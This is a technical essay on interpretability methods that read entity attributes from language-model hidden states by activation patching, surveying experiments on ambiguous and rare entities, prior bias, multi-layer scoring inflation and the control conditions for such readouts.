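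When several entities share a name, the model will probably describe the best-known one. *You are grounded!* (2020) prompted GPT-2-era models with "[name] is a" for common first names, then trained classifiers to identify the name from the generated text. Names of people prominent in the news were among the easiest to identify. So were "Virginia" and "Irma", presumably because of the state and the hurricane.

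A fluent description can also combine two people. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models from 2023 a question about a shared name and a document on each entity with that name. One question asked when Senator Grundy served, and the documents described two senators, Joseph and Felix Grundy. Llama 2 7B answered that he sat in the Senate from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Even with two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a complete answer that kept the entities separate for only 58% of questions, and Mistral 7B did so for 43%.

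These models are old, and they made the errors while reading documents, not while decoding a hidden state. But a patched description of "Michael Jordan" might similarly call the athlete a professor, so it makes sense to check more than one attribute.

### A paired-context test

A direct test would put the same name in two contexts, such as "The dunk contest had one clear favourite, Michael Jordan" and "The paper on topic models had one clear author, Michael Jordan", and ask for an attribute that differs between the two people. US state of birth is a better choice than profession, because neither sentence mentions it, while the hidden state could pick up profession from the context. The athlete was born in New York and the statistician in Louisiana.

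The test would go as follows:

1. Ask the model the question in plain text after each context, and keep only the names for which it gets both answers right. Otherwise a miss may be a knowledge gap.
2. Patch the state at "Jordan" from each context into the same target prompt, such as "The US state of birth of x". Count a success only if both answers are right. A readout that always describes the athlete gets half of the single answers right but none of the pairs.
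3. Move the cue after the name. The two states are now identical, so the outputs should be too. If they differ, the code is probably reading the wrong position.
4. Give the model each of these sentences twice and read the second mention. If the pairs now succeed, the missing context was the problem.
5. Replace "Michael Jordan" with an unrelated name and keep the cues. If "Louisiana" still follows the topic-model sentence, the answer comes from the cue and not from the person.

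*AmbigDocs* could supply many of the names. It has about 36,000 questions built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each with different answers for different entities that share a name. The first step would remove many of these names, because many of the entities are obscure and the models in that study were given documents to read.

If the pairs succeed with the cue in front and the control with an unrelated name fails, the readout depends on which person is meant, not just on how the name is spelled. If the pairs fail at every layer, the readout may have missed which person is meant, or the model may not identify the person until a later token. A classifier trained on the same states could help distinguish these explanations, provided a second classifier, trained only on the words of the cue, does clearly worse.

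## Why do rare entities give poor readouts?

A name that is rare in the training data can give a poor readout even if it belongs to only one entity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took popular and rare names from PopQA, a question-answering dataset that records how popular each entity is. They used each name alone as the source prompt and patched states from it into the prompt that asks for a description. The rare names scored much lower in both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Vicuna models.

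The score, RougeL, measures word overlap with Wikipedia's description. Suppose Wikipedia describes someone as "American actor and rapper" and the readout is "American politician". The two share one word, which is half of the readout and a quarter of Wikipedia's description. RougeL is the harmonic mean of these shares, so a description of the wrong person can score 0.33 out of 1.

Two other measures, one based on single shared words and one on sentence embeddings, showed similar trends. But the paper does not report testing whether Vicuna could describe these entities when given their names in plain text. The gap may therefore reflect what the models know, how well the readout works, or both.

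### Does a larger model reveal knowledge or add it?

The same experiment also patched states from the 7B model into the 13B model. This generally improved the descriptions of both popular and rare entities. The 13B model may have been better at describing what the 7B state identified, or it may have added facts that the 7B model never learned.

The describing model's skill probably explains part of the gain, because scores also rose for popular entities, which both models are likely to know. Results from the Pythia models support this. The smaller model described its own states better than the larger one did, and patching from the smaller into the larger was less effective. The result evidently depends heavily on which model writes the description.

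Asking both models about each entity in plain text could separate the two explanations. If only the 13B model can answer, a correct cross-model readout shows that the 7B state contained enough to identify the entity, but the fact came from the larger model. If only the 7B model can answer, a correct readout is good evidence that its state contained the fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't report results split this way. Larger models usually store more rare facts, so the improvement for rare entities is weak evidence about which facts the 7B model stores.

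Patching between the two models also requires a learned map. A map fitted to ordinary text is trained on few rare names, so it may transfer their states less accurately.

### Four possible causes

A poor readout for a rare entity can have at least four causes, which call for different tests:

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | It fails with the written name in every wording, in multiple-choice questions and after step-by-step reasoning |
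| The state identifies the entity weakly or late | The plain-text answer is right, and the readout improves at later source layers or raises the right value's probability without putting it first |
| The model did not assemble the name | A prompt to repeat the name returns only its last part or a different word |
| The readout drifts to a better-known entity | The prompt to repeat the name returns all of it, but the description fits someone more famous |

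The PopQA experiment can't show whether rare entities take longer to resolve, because it stops at layer 10 and placeholder contamination could hide a late peak. A better test would patch every source layer into one early target layer and compare which source layers work best for popular and rare entities. To detect a weak state, a researcher can compare the probability of the correct value with its probability when the state comes from an unrelated name.

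Rare names often split into many tokens, so poor assembly of those tokens is a plausible cause, although Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency mattered more than its length. If a different spelling with fewer tokens fixes both the repetition and the attribute, poor assembly was probably the problem.

Drift occurs even with famous names. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' traces for Vicuna 13B, readouts from the first two layers describe "Queen Victoria" as the lingerie company Victoria's Secret and "Dwayne Johnson" as Johnson & Johnson. In Pythia 12B, "Saturday Night Live" is first described as the concert promoter Live Nation. The right entity appears by layer 3 in all three cases. For a little-known person named Johnson, later layers may never add enough information to shift the readout away from the company. If the model also confuses the two in plain text, the readout may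 accurately reflect the model's own confusion.

### Are rare facts missing or hard to recall?

A model can fail on rare entities even when it has learned the facts, although researchers have often attributed such failures to missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, comparing the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 94.5% of the rare facts in their original context, almost as many as the 99.5% for popular ones. But it could reliably answer differently worded and reversed questions about only 63.3% of the rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

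This suggests that a frontier model has stored most of these rare facts but can't always retrieve them when asked. A patching readout may have the same difficulty, since it replaces the original passage with a short prompt and a single vector. The original passages, about 100 words long, could also have helped the model guess, although the benchmark was designed to exclude guessable answers.

Patching experiments mostly use much smaller models, where missing knowledge is a bigger problem. In the same study, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to reproduce 85% of all the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed on 23%. We therefore can't safely assume that a model of around 8 billion parameters has stored a rare fact, or that it hasn't.

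Rare facts can also have more than one documented answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on long-tail facts for which sources give several accounts. The most common failure was recalling only some of the accounts. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every account for 5.48% of the questions on average, and the best model above a trillion parameters did so for 52.38%. Checking a readout against a single listed answer is therefore especially risky for such facts.

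### Signs that a model recognises an entity

Before answering a question about an entity, models partly represent whether they know that entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

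They then used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. For each direction, they calculated the difference between how often it was active at the last token of known names and at the last token of unknown names. The directions that best separated known names from unknown ones did so across all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation increased until about layer 9 and then levelled off. One direction was active for the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another for the real names "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

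Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about an entity. Strengthening the "known" direction led it to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend less to unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to known entities too.

This could make rare entities harder to read by patching, because the copied state carries the "unknown" signal into the second run. If the attention heads in that run respond to the signal in the same way, they will take less information from the patched state, and the target prompt will influence the output more. The readout could then miss an attribute that the state contains. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test patching readouts, but one could remove this direction from the state before patching and see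 whether the answers improve.

Their labels are imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a model can guess some attributes. Suppose it knows nothing about a song but guesses each of four attributes correctly 20% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of at least two correct answers is

$$1 - 0.8^4 - 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^3 \approx 18\%$$

Nearly one in five unknown songs would then count as known. Leaving out the intermediate cases also makes the two groups easier to separate than they would be in practice, where many rare entities are partly known.

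### Predicting how much a model knows

Gottesman and Geva (2024) treated familiarity as a matter of degree in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They trained a probe called KEEN to predict the share of questions about an entity that a model would answer correctly. The probe reads hidden states at the last token of the entity's name, from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. The data covered 3,472 PopQA entities with about five questions each, and they tested the probe on entities that were not in the training set.

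For six models released between 2019 and 2023, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy. The correlation for the entity's Wikipedia page views was only 0.25 to 0.32, so they explained at most about a tenth of the variation. Part of the difference arises because page views are so unevenly distributed. Gottesman and Geva found that the logarithm of page views had a correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, almost the same as the probe's 0.66. Still, dividing entities into popular and rare is only a rough substitute for testing what a model knows.

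The probe worked just as well on vocabulary projections as on hidden states. High scores for tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" predicted better answers, while many of the tokens that predicted worse ones were numbers, abbreviations or word endings. A projection full of fragments may therefore suggest that the model knows little about an entity. This is weak evidence for a single name, however, and useless in early layers, where fragments are common anyway.

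A recognisable token isn't necessarily an attribute of the entity, either. In Pythia 12B, "Senator" scored highly for Beau Biden and Chelsea Clinton, neither of whom has been a senator. The token reflects their connection to politics, but it would be wrong as a readout of their office.

Gottesman and Geva also found a case where patching recovered information missing from the model's answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on text about one entity at a time, which made it worse at answering questions about other entities. They picked 85 of these other entities for which KEEN's score had not fallen. The model's average accuracy on questions about them had dropped from 50% to 24%.

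They then copied the states at all tokens of the entity's name from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers at those positions. Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points on average, almost to its original level. So the fine-tuned model still encoded much of the information but suppressed it in later layers. Because of how these 85 entities were selected, the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

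KEEN estimates a model's accuracy across many questions about an entity, so it can't show whether a particular readout failed. A high score for Napoleon doesn't show that the model can correctly name the military academy he attended. KEEN and the method for finding familiarity directions both require labelled examples, so they can supplement a training-free readout but are not training-free themselves.

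### Asking the model first

The most direct control for missing knowledge is to run the target prompt with the entity's real name, as in the GPT-J experiment. A correct answer rules out missing knowledge, but a wrong answer doesn't confirm it, because the model may have the fact and fail to recall it.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Random tokens lowered accuracy, so merely starting the answer for the model doesn't explain the improvement.

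The right first token also reveals part of the answer, which could help a model guess the rest. Sok and colleagues report that the models could also solve most of the corrected questions through their own sampled reasoning, without the hint, which makes it more likely that they already had the knowledge. The study didn't focus on rare entities, so its figures don't measure how many rare facts direct questions would fail to retrieve.

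Reasoning is therefore a useful second check after a wrong answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Models designed for reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that failed the storage test.

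Asking a model whether it knows an entity is less reliable. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various entities, and it leaned towards yes even for unknown ones.

Whether an entity counts as known also depends on the rule for combining answers to several questions. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) withheld entity names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether models could recall them, using three prompt formats. An entity counted as known if the model recalled its name in any format. By this rule, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each recalled roughly half of the entities.

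*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses a much stricter rule, requiring a model to answer all four of its questions reliably. Whether a model appears knowledgeable can depend on the rule. For example, a model with a 40% chance of answering each of three independent questions correctly would get at least one right 78% of the time, but all three only 6% of the time.

A researcher can use both rules by sorting facts by whether the model gets them right in every wording, some wordings or none. A readout failure is clearest when the model gets every wording right, and a knowledge gap is most plausible when it gets none right. The questions should also run in the same direction as the readout, from the entity's name to the attribute. The test in Brink and colleagues' study instead asks for the name. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the source text's order and 74% in the reverse order, so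 success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other.

### What a filter on known facts removes

Keeping only facts that a model answers correctly prevents missing knowledge from counting against the readout. But it also removes most rare entities if the model knows few facts about them, and the remaining sample can make the readout look more general than it is. An invented example shows the problem:

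| | Popular entities | Rare entities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Known to the model | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct readouts | 72 | 4 | 76 |

The readout works for only 40% of the rare entities whose attributes the model can recall. The combined accuracy is still 76% because popular entities make up 90% of the filtered sample. The ten rare entities that passed the filter are probably the ones the model recalls best, so even 40% may be too high for facts that are harder for it to recall.

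The filter can also change the mix of topics. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish their known examples from their unknown ones using only the text of the passages. The classifiers reached F1 scores of about 0.65 to 0.68, somewhat better than guessing. Words for countries and nationalities were more common in the known examples, while phrases such as "born in" were more common in the unknown ones. A filtered benchmark may therefore contain more questions about countries and fewer about individual people than the original.

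The accuracies from the GPT-J attribute experiment apply only to facts that passed a knowledge filter, and the paper doesn't break them down by popularity. The PopQA experiment compares popular and rare entities but has no knowledge filter, so neither experiment shows how well patching works for facts a model knows about rare entities.

To find out, a researcher could report how many entities in each popularity group pass the filter and how many of those give a correct readout. A better test would match popular and rare facts by the probability the model gives the correct value in plain text. If the model gives the correct birthplace a probability of about 80% for both popular and rare entities, but patching works much less often for the rare ones, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, and the readout itself would seem to work worse for rare entities.

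## When does the answer come from the model's prior and not the patched state?

With rare entities, a patching readout mostly misses attributes, but it can also make the opposite error and return a plausible value that depends little on the patched state. If a researcher takes the state at "broccoli" from "Here is a purple broccoli" and patches it into a question about colour, the model may well answer "green". Because broccoli is usually green, the model could have given that answer without the patch. The same answer would have counted as correct if the source text hadn't mentioned a colour.

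### Green or purple?

*Faithful-Patchscopes* measures how often this happens. For each of 1,146 everyday nouns, it takes the two colours that appear with the noun most often in a large sample of web text. The source prompt gives the noun its second most common colour, and the target prompt offers both, as in "The color of x is green or purple?" The experiment copies the state of each of the noun's tokens to a separate "x" in the target prompt, and averages the results over both orders of the colours. A readout succeeds if the model answers with the colour from the source prompt.

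The four models are Llama2-7b-chat (2023), Llama3-8b-Instruct and Llama3.2-1b-Instruct (both 2024), and Qwen3-4b-Instruct (2025). Each has its own list of biased nouns. A noun is biased if the model picks its usual colour in either order when given the written noun without context. The lists range from 166 nouns for Llama2-7b to 516 for Qwen3-4b.

The readout returned the source colour less often on biased nouns than on the remaining nouns, with an average drop of 18.84% and a range of 11.84% to 28.47%. Across the four models, success rates on biased nouns were 23% to 48%, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two colours at random.

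The paper traces the bias to word frequency, measured as how often a noun appears with its first colour minus how often it appears with its second. In Llama3.2-1b, the odds that a noun was biased were 9.3 times as high for each increase of one standard deviation in this difference. In the other models, they were 5.7 to 6.6 times as high.

Frequency is a weaker predictor than those figures suggest. The AUC for Llama3.2-1b was only 0.62, so a random biased noun has a larger frequency gap than a random unbiased one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A few very common nouns probably inflate the standard deviation, so most nouns differ by only a small fraction of it. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the odds by just 1.25. The regression also predicts the model's preference in plain text, not whether a particular readout fails.

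### Did the state hold the colour?

The paper attributes the drop to the prior overriding a colour that the state contains. But by definition, the model prefers the usual colour for the biased nouns, so they would score lower even if the states contained no colour.

The success rates of 23% to 48% don't show whether the answer comes from the prior or the patched state either. The paper selected these nouns so that the rate would be close to zero with the written noun and no context, which means the patch changed something. It may have carried "purple" into the second run, or it may have conveyed "broccoli" less clearly than the written word does, so that the model guessed more often. Patching in a state from "Here is a broccoli" would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

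The paper's direct evidence about the states comes from vocabulary projection, used to find layers where the source colour scores higher than the usual one. For this measurement, the paper adds a question such as "What color is broccoli?" after the source sentence. The readout copies the state at the first "broccoli", which the added question cannot change. If the question made the colour visible, it did so at a later position.

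The choice of layer could also lower the scores. The paper selects layer 21 for Llama3-8b, which is about the layer where replacing an entity's state stopped changing the answer in *Relation Before Entity*. Llama3-8b also had the lowest success rate on colours, 23%. Some of those failures may be answers other than "green", because the score counts any answer without the source colour as a failure.

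### Subtracting the prior

*Faithful-Patchscopes* proposes a correction called BALOR, which compares two runs. One uses the target prompt with the patched state, and the other uses the same prompt with the noun written out, which shows what the model would answer without the source text. The corrected probabilities are

$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,l_{\text{patched}}(y) - \alpha\,l_{\text{name}}(y)\big]$$

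where $l$ is a token's score before softmax and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With invented scores and $\alpha = 1$, the calculation for broccoli looks like this:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Patched state | 5 | 4 |
| Name written out | 6 | 2 |
| Corrected score | 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 | 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 |

The probability of "purple" relative to "green" rises from 27% to 88%. "Green" still had the higher score in the patched run, but its lead had shrunk from 4 points to 1, and the correction amplifies that change. In general, if $d$ is the score of "purple" minus that of "green", then

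$$d_{\text{corrected}} = d_{\text{patched}} + \alpha\,(d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{name}})$$

In the example this is $-1 + 3\alpha$, so "purple" is ahead once $\alpha$ exceeds one third. The paper proves more generally that if the patch shifts the balance towards a token, however slightly, a large enough $\alpha$ will put that token ahead.

To generate longer answers, BALOR repeats the calculation for every token. It worked most reliably when both runs continued with the same corrected token, because otherwise the two texts diverge. The table shows this version's percentage success rates on biased nouns. In the open-ended format, the target prompt gives examples of other nouns with their second most common colours and lists no options.

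| Model | Two options, patching alone | Two options, BALOR | Open-ended, patching alone | Open-ended, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 37.1 | 49.4 | 5.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama3.2-1b | 39.1 | 71.7 | 14.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 23.4 | 56.4 | 11.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4b | 48.2 | 73.5 | 18.4 | 68.9 |

The paper reports a gain of up to 33%, which matches Llama3-8b's increase of 33 percentage points with two options, a relative increase of more than 100%. BALOR also helped in most tests on gender, culture and age. Instructing the model to use only the evidence in the input was far less reliable. One such instruction raised Llama3.2-1b's success rate on gender from 3% to 47% but lowered Qwen3-4b's from 35% to 2%.

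The open-ended results are the best evidence that the states contain the colour. If the patch had only blurred the noun, subtracting the prior would have favoured unlikely words in general. Instead, it picked out the colour from the source prompt in half to two thirds of cases.

### When does the subtraction mislead?

When there are two options, the right answer in this benchmark is always the colour the model would not normally choose. A method that always picked the less likely option would score 100% without reading the state, so the two-option gains are weaker evidence than they seem.

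Suppose the state from "Here is a broccoli" gives the same scores as in the example, 5 for "green" and 4 for "purple", because a patched noun is less distinct than a written one. BALOR would return "purple" even though the sentence doesn't mention that colour.

The correction could also spoil a correct answer. If the source is "Here is a green broccoli" and "green" leads "purple" by 3 points in the patched run and by 4 with the written name, the corrected lead is $3 - \alpha$. "Purple" wins if $\alpha$ is above 3, and the paper's experiments included values up to 4.

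The risk is greatest for attributes that a model has stored about an entity. For the capital of France, BALOR subtracts the association that the researcher wants to read. Suppose "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 3 points in the patched run and by 6 when the prompt contains the word "France". The corrected lead is $3 - 3\alpha$, so the two cities tie at $\alpha = 1$, and "Lyon" leads above that.

For stored attributes, subtracting the scores averaged over runs with other countries' states makes more sense. If "Paris" leads "Lyon" by only 1 point on average in those runs, the correction increases its lead for France from 3 to $3 + 2\alpha$. The subtraction removes the prompt's general preference for Paris and keeps what depends on France. *Faithful-Patchscopes* doesn't test this variant.

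### People with shuffled attributes

Some information, unlike a colour mentioned in the source text, is in the model's parameters. Li and colleagues tested this kind with PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite sport. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 36,000 short biographies and interviews. They then took its hidden states from the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name, and patched them into the original Llama, which had not seen these texts.

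In the first version, the attributes suit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket, which a model could guess from his name. *PersonaQA-Shuffled* reassigns the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. A reader should now succeed if it extracts what the fine-tuned model learned, but not if it guesses from the name.

The patching readout scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games, far above the 3% and 0% for a Llama given the name and the question but no hidden state. But patching had 32 tries per question, one for each target layer, while the plain prompt had only one. Li and colleagues therefore ran the plain prompt 32 times with different random seeds and counted a success if any answer was right. They also scored the original patching outputs against the unshuffled facts, which the fine-tuned model had never seen. The table shows the results in percent.

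| Attribute | Patching, 32 layers | Plain prompt, 1 try | Plain prompt, 32 tries | Patching, unshuffled facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Music genre | 10 | 2 | 7 | 39 |
| Sport | 24 | 3 | 19 | 41 |
| Board game | 27 | 0 | 19 | 47 |

When patching and the plain prompt get the same number of tries, most of patching's advantage disappears. Patching still scores a few points higher on four attributes. Li and colleagues attribute this to long-winded answers from the plain prompt that don't reach the value within 20 tokens, but they didn't test that explanation. Random sampling also probably gives more varied answers than patching into neighbouring layers, so 32 samples may overstate the role of luck. The comparison shows that luck could account for most of the score, but it can't exclude a small contribution from the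 patched state.

The last column shows that the readout matched the facts suggested by the names better than the facts the source model had learned. A default answer such as "chess" for everyone would fit both sets about equally well, because shuffling doesn't change how common each value is. The state must therefore have carried some information about the name, and many of the answers came from the original Llama's own associations with it.

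The same pattern was much stronger for LIT, a method that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about hidden states. Its answers matched the country suggested by the name in 94% of cases and the country the source model had learned in 3%.

A third version, *PersonaQA-Fantasy*, uses made-up names and values, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The fine-tuned model recalled between 50% and 92% of these facts in plain text, depending on the attribute, but patching and LIT both scored zero. Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and patched states from the ordinary Llama into a model they had trained on a similar invented world. Patching returned the right value in 24% to 50% of cases, although the source model had never learned these facts. With at most ten possible values per attribute, luck probably contributed too.

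A reader may also need only a rough idea of the source text to identify some attributes. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from a single hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B. The reconstructions were poor, and one changed "Pizza Hut Park" to "Emirates Stadium". Even so, a Llama model given only the reconstruction and the question named the right currency 44% of the time, compared with 31% for the patching readout. For constellations, it was right 5% of the time, compared with 28% for the patching readout.

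### How much does scoring any target layer inflate the results?

The 32 tries come from the any-layer rule that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used in their GPT-J experiment. If a state with no useful information still yielded the right value 5% of the time at each of the 28 layers, and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 76\%$$

Real layers are not independent, because all 28 runs use the same source state, prompt and parameters, and each layer changes its input only modestly. If a patch at layer 5 produces "Chicago", a patch at layer 6 probably will too. The chance would be 30% if the layers behaved like seven independent groups, and would stay at 5% if they always agreed.

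Agreement between layers doesn't help if the prompt itself makes the right value likely, because testing one fixed layer is then as misleading as testing 28. Testing every layer also includes late ones, where much of the generated text can depend on the prompt and the leftover placeholder rather than the patch, so the answer the prompt makes most likely will probably appear in at least one attempt.

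The problem is worse when a method can choose both the source and target layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues reported 50% accuracy for patching on two-step questions, compared with 19.57% for ordinary generation and 35.71% for step-by-step prompting. Patching was counted as successful if any pair of source and target layers worked, which gives 1,600 pairs in a 40-layer model, while each baseline had one try. With 1,600 independent tries, a 0.1% chance of success per try would produce at least one success 80% of the time. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to step-by-step prompting.

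Li and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B show how much lower a score can be when the layers are fixed. The first column averages over source layers 1 to 15 and counts a success at any target layer. The second column uses only source layer 15 and the first target layer.

| Attribute | Any target layer (%) | One fixed pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 31 | 11 |
| Country a food comes from | 21 | 9 |
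| Position an athlete plays | 41 | 8 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 73 | 16 |
| Company behind a product | 32 | 7 |
| Constellation of a star | 28 | 6 |

The average falls from 38% to just under 10%. Not all of the difference is luck, because this pair may be a poor one and different entities may need different layers.

The scores also varied between runs. When Li and colleagues ran the same patching evaluation one input at a time instead of in parallel on several processors, the average score over the six attributes rose from 38% to 49%. A difference of a few points between a readout and its baseline therefore means little unless it recurs in repeated runs.

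### How do defenders of these methods respond?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues claimed only that the model's remaining computation can get from the patched state to the value, not that the state itself contains the value. This is a good reply to the objection that later layers add knowledge, but it doesn't address answers that the prompt would produce regardless of the entity.

The *PersonaQA-Fantasy* result is limited evidence about ordinary attribute extraction, because a state that identifies Gravos Brixuna can't help a model that has never learned anything about him. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the state failed to identify him. The experiment does show that a patching readout can't be relied on to transfer facts between models with different knowledge. A closer test of the usual method would use the model trained on shuffled facts both to produce the state and to read it.

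Some of the GPT-J scores are also too high to be mostly luck. Patching produced the right chief executive for 47.8% of companies, compared with 5.0% for a trained classifier. The original dataset contains 287 different chief executives, so a random output would rarely name the right one. Even a generous 0.5% chance of a correct answer at each of 28 independent layers would give a score of only 13%. The objection that the scores reflect luck is much stronger for the phase of a substance.

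*Activation Oracles* (2025) partly defends trained readers. It trains language models to explain hidden states and tests them on PersonaQA. For Llama and Qwen, these readers answered yes/no questions about the people in PersonaQA better than the fine-tuned models themselves did. The paper suggests that the readers may reach information that the source model has difficulty using in that format. It also notes that yes/no questions may be easier, and that the hidden states may not represent these people robustly. The result supports the idea that hidden states contain readable knowledge, but it provides little evidence about readouts without training.

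Li and colleagues call the approach promising and ask for tests that control where the knowledge comes from. They suggest, for example, collecting questions that two models answer differently. If the reading model changes its answer when it receives the other model's states, that would suggest it is using those states.

### Control conditions

These controls assume that the researcher has already checked whether the model has learned the fact. Each one tests for a different way the model could answer correctly without using the patched state.

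| Control | Procedure | Result that casts doubt on the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched prompt | Run the target prompt with the ordinary "x" | The right value still appears |
| Another entity's state | Patch in Peru's state and look for "New York City" | The value appears about as often as with the right state |
| Fixed layer pair | Choose the pair on some entities and test it on others | The score falls to the level of the other controls |
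| Counterfactual attribute | Use both "purple broccoli" and "green broccoli" as sources | The answer is the same for both |
| Equal tries | Give the baseline as many outputs as the readout | The baseline catches up |

The unpatched prompt is the easiest control, but it can underestimate the prior, because a model given a bare "x" may start writing about variables. Patching in another entity's state avoids this. That entity should be of the same kind, since a state that encodes only "basketball player" is enough to make "guard" a good guess for an athlete's position. Using several such entities for each question shows which values the prompt tends to produce.

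Counterfactual attributes show whether an answer comes from the patched state only when they are paired with the usual ones. A method that avoids the usual answer can do well if tested only on purple broccoli, and a method that ignores the state can do well if tested only on green broccoli. Requiring both answers to be right rules out both shortcuts. For stored facts, the equivalent test is to fine-tune two copies of a model on different facts about the same people and use each copy to read its own states.

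Running another entity's state through exactly the same layers also solves the problem of dependent tries. The resulting hit rate already reflects how similar the layers' outputs are, so nobody has to assume independence. If $p$ is the score with the right state and $c$ the score with the control, a rough estimate of how often the state really supplied the answer is

$$r = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

This estimate assumes lucky hits are equally common whether or not the state holds the information. If the readout scores 60% and the control 35%, the estimate is 38%. For *PersonaQA-Shuffled*, with the plain prompt and 32 tries as the control, the estimate is about 6% for sports and 10% for board games, compared with original scores of 24% and 27%.
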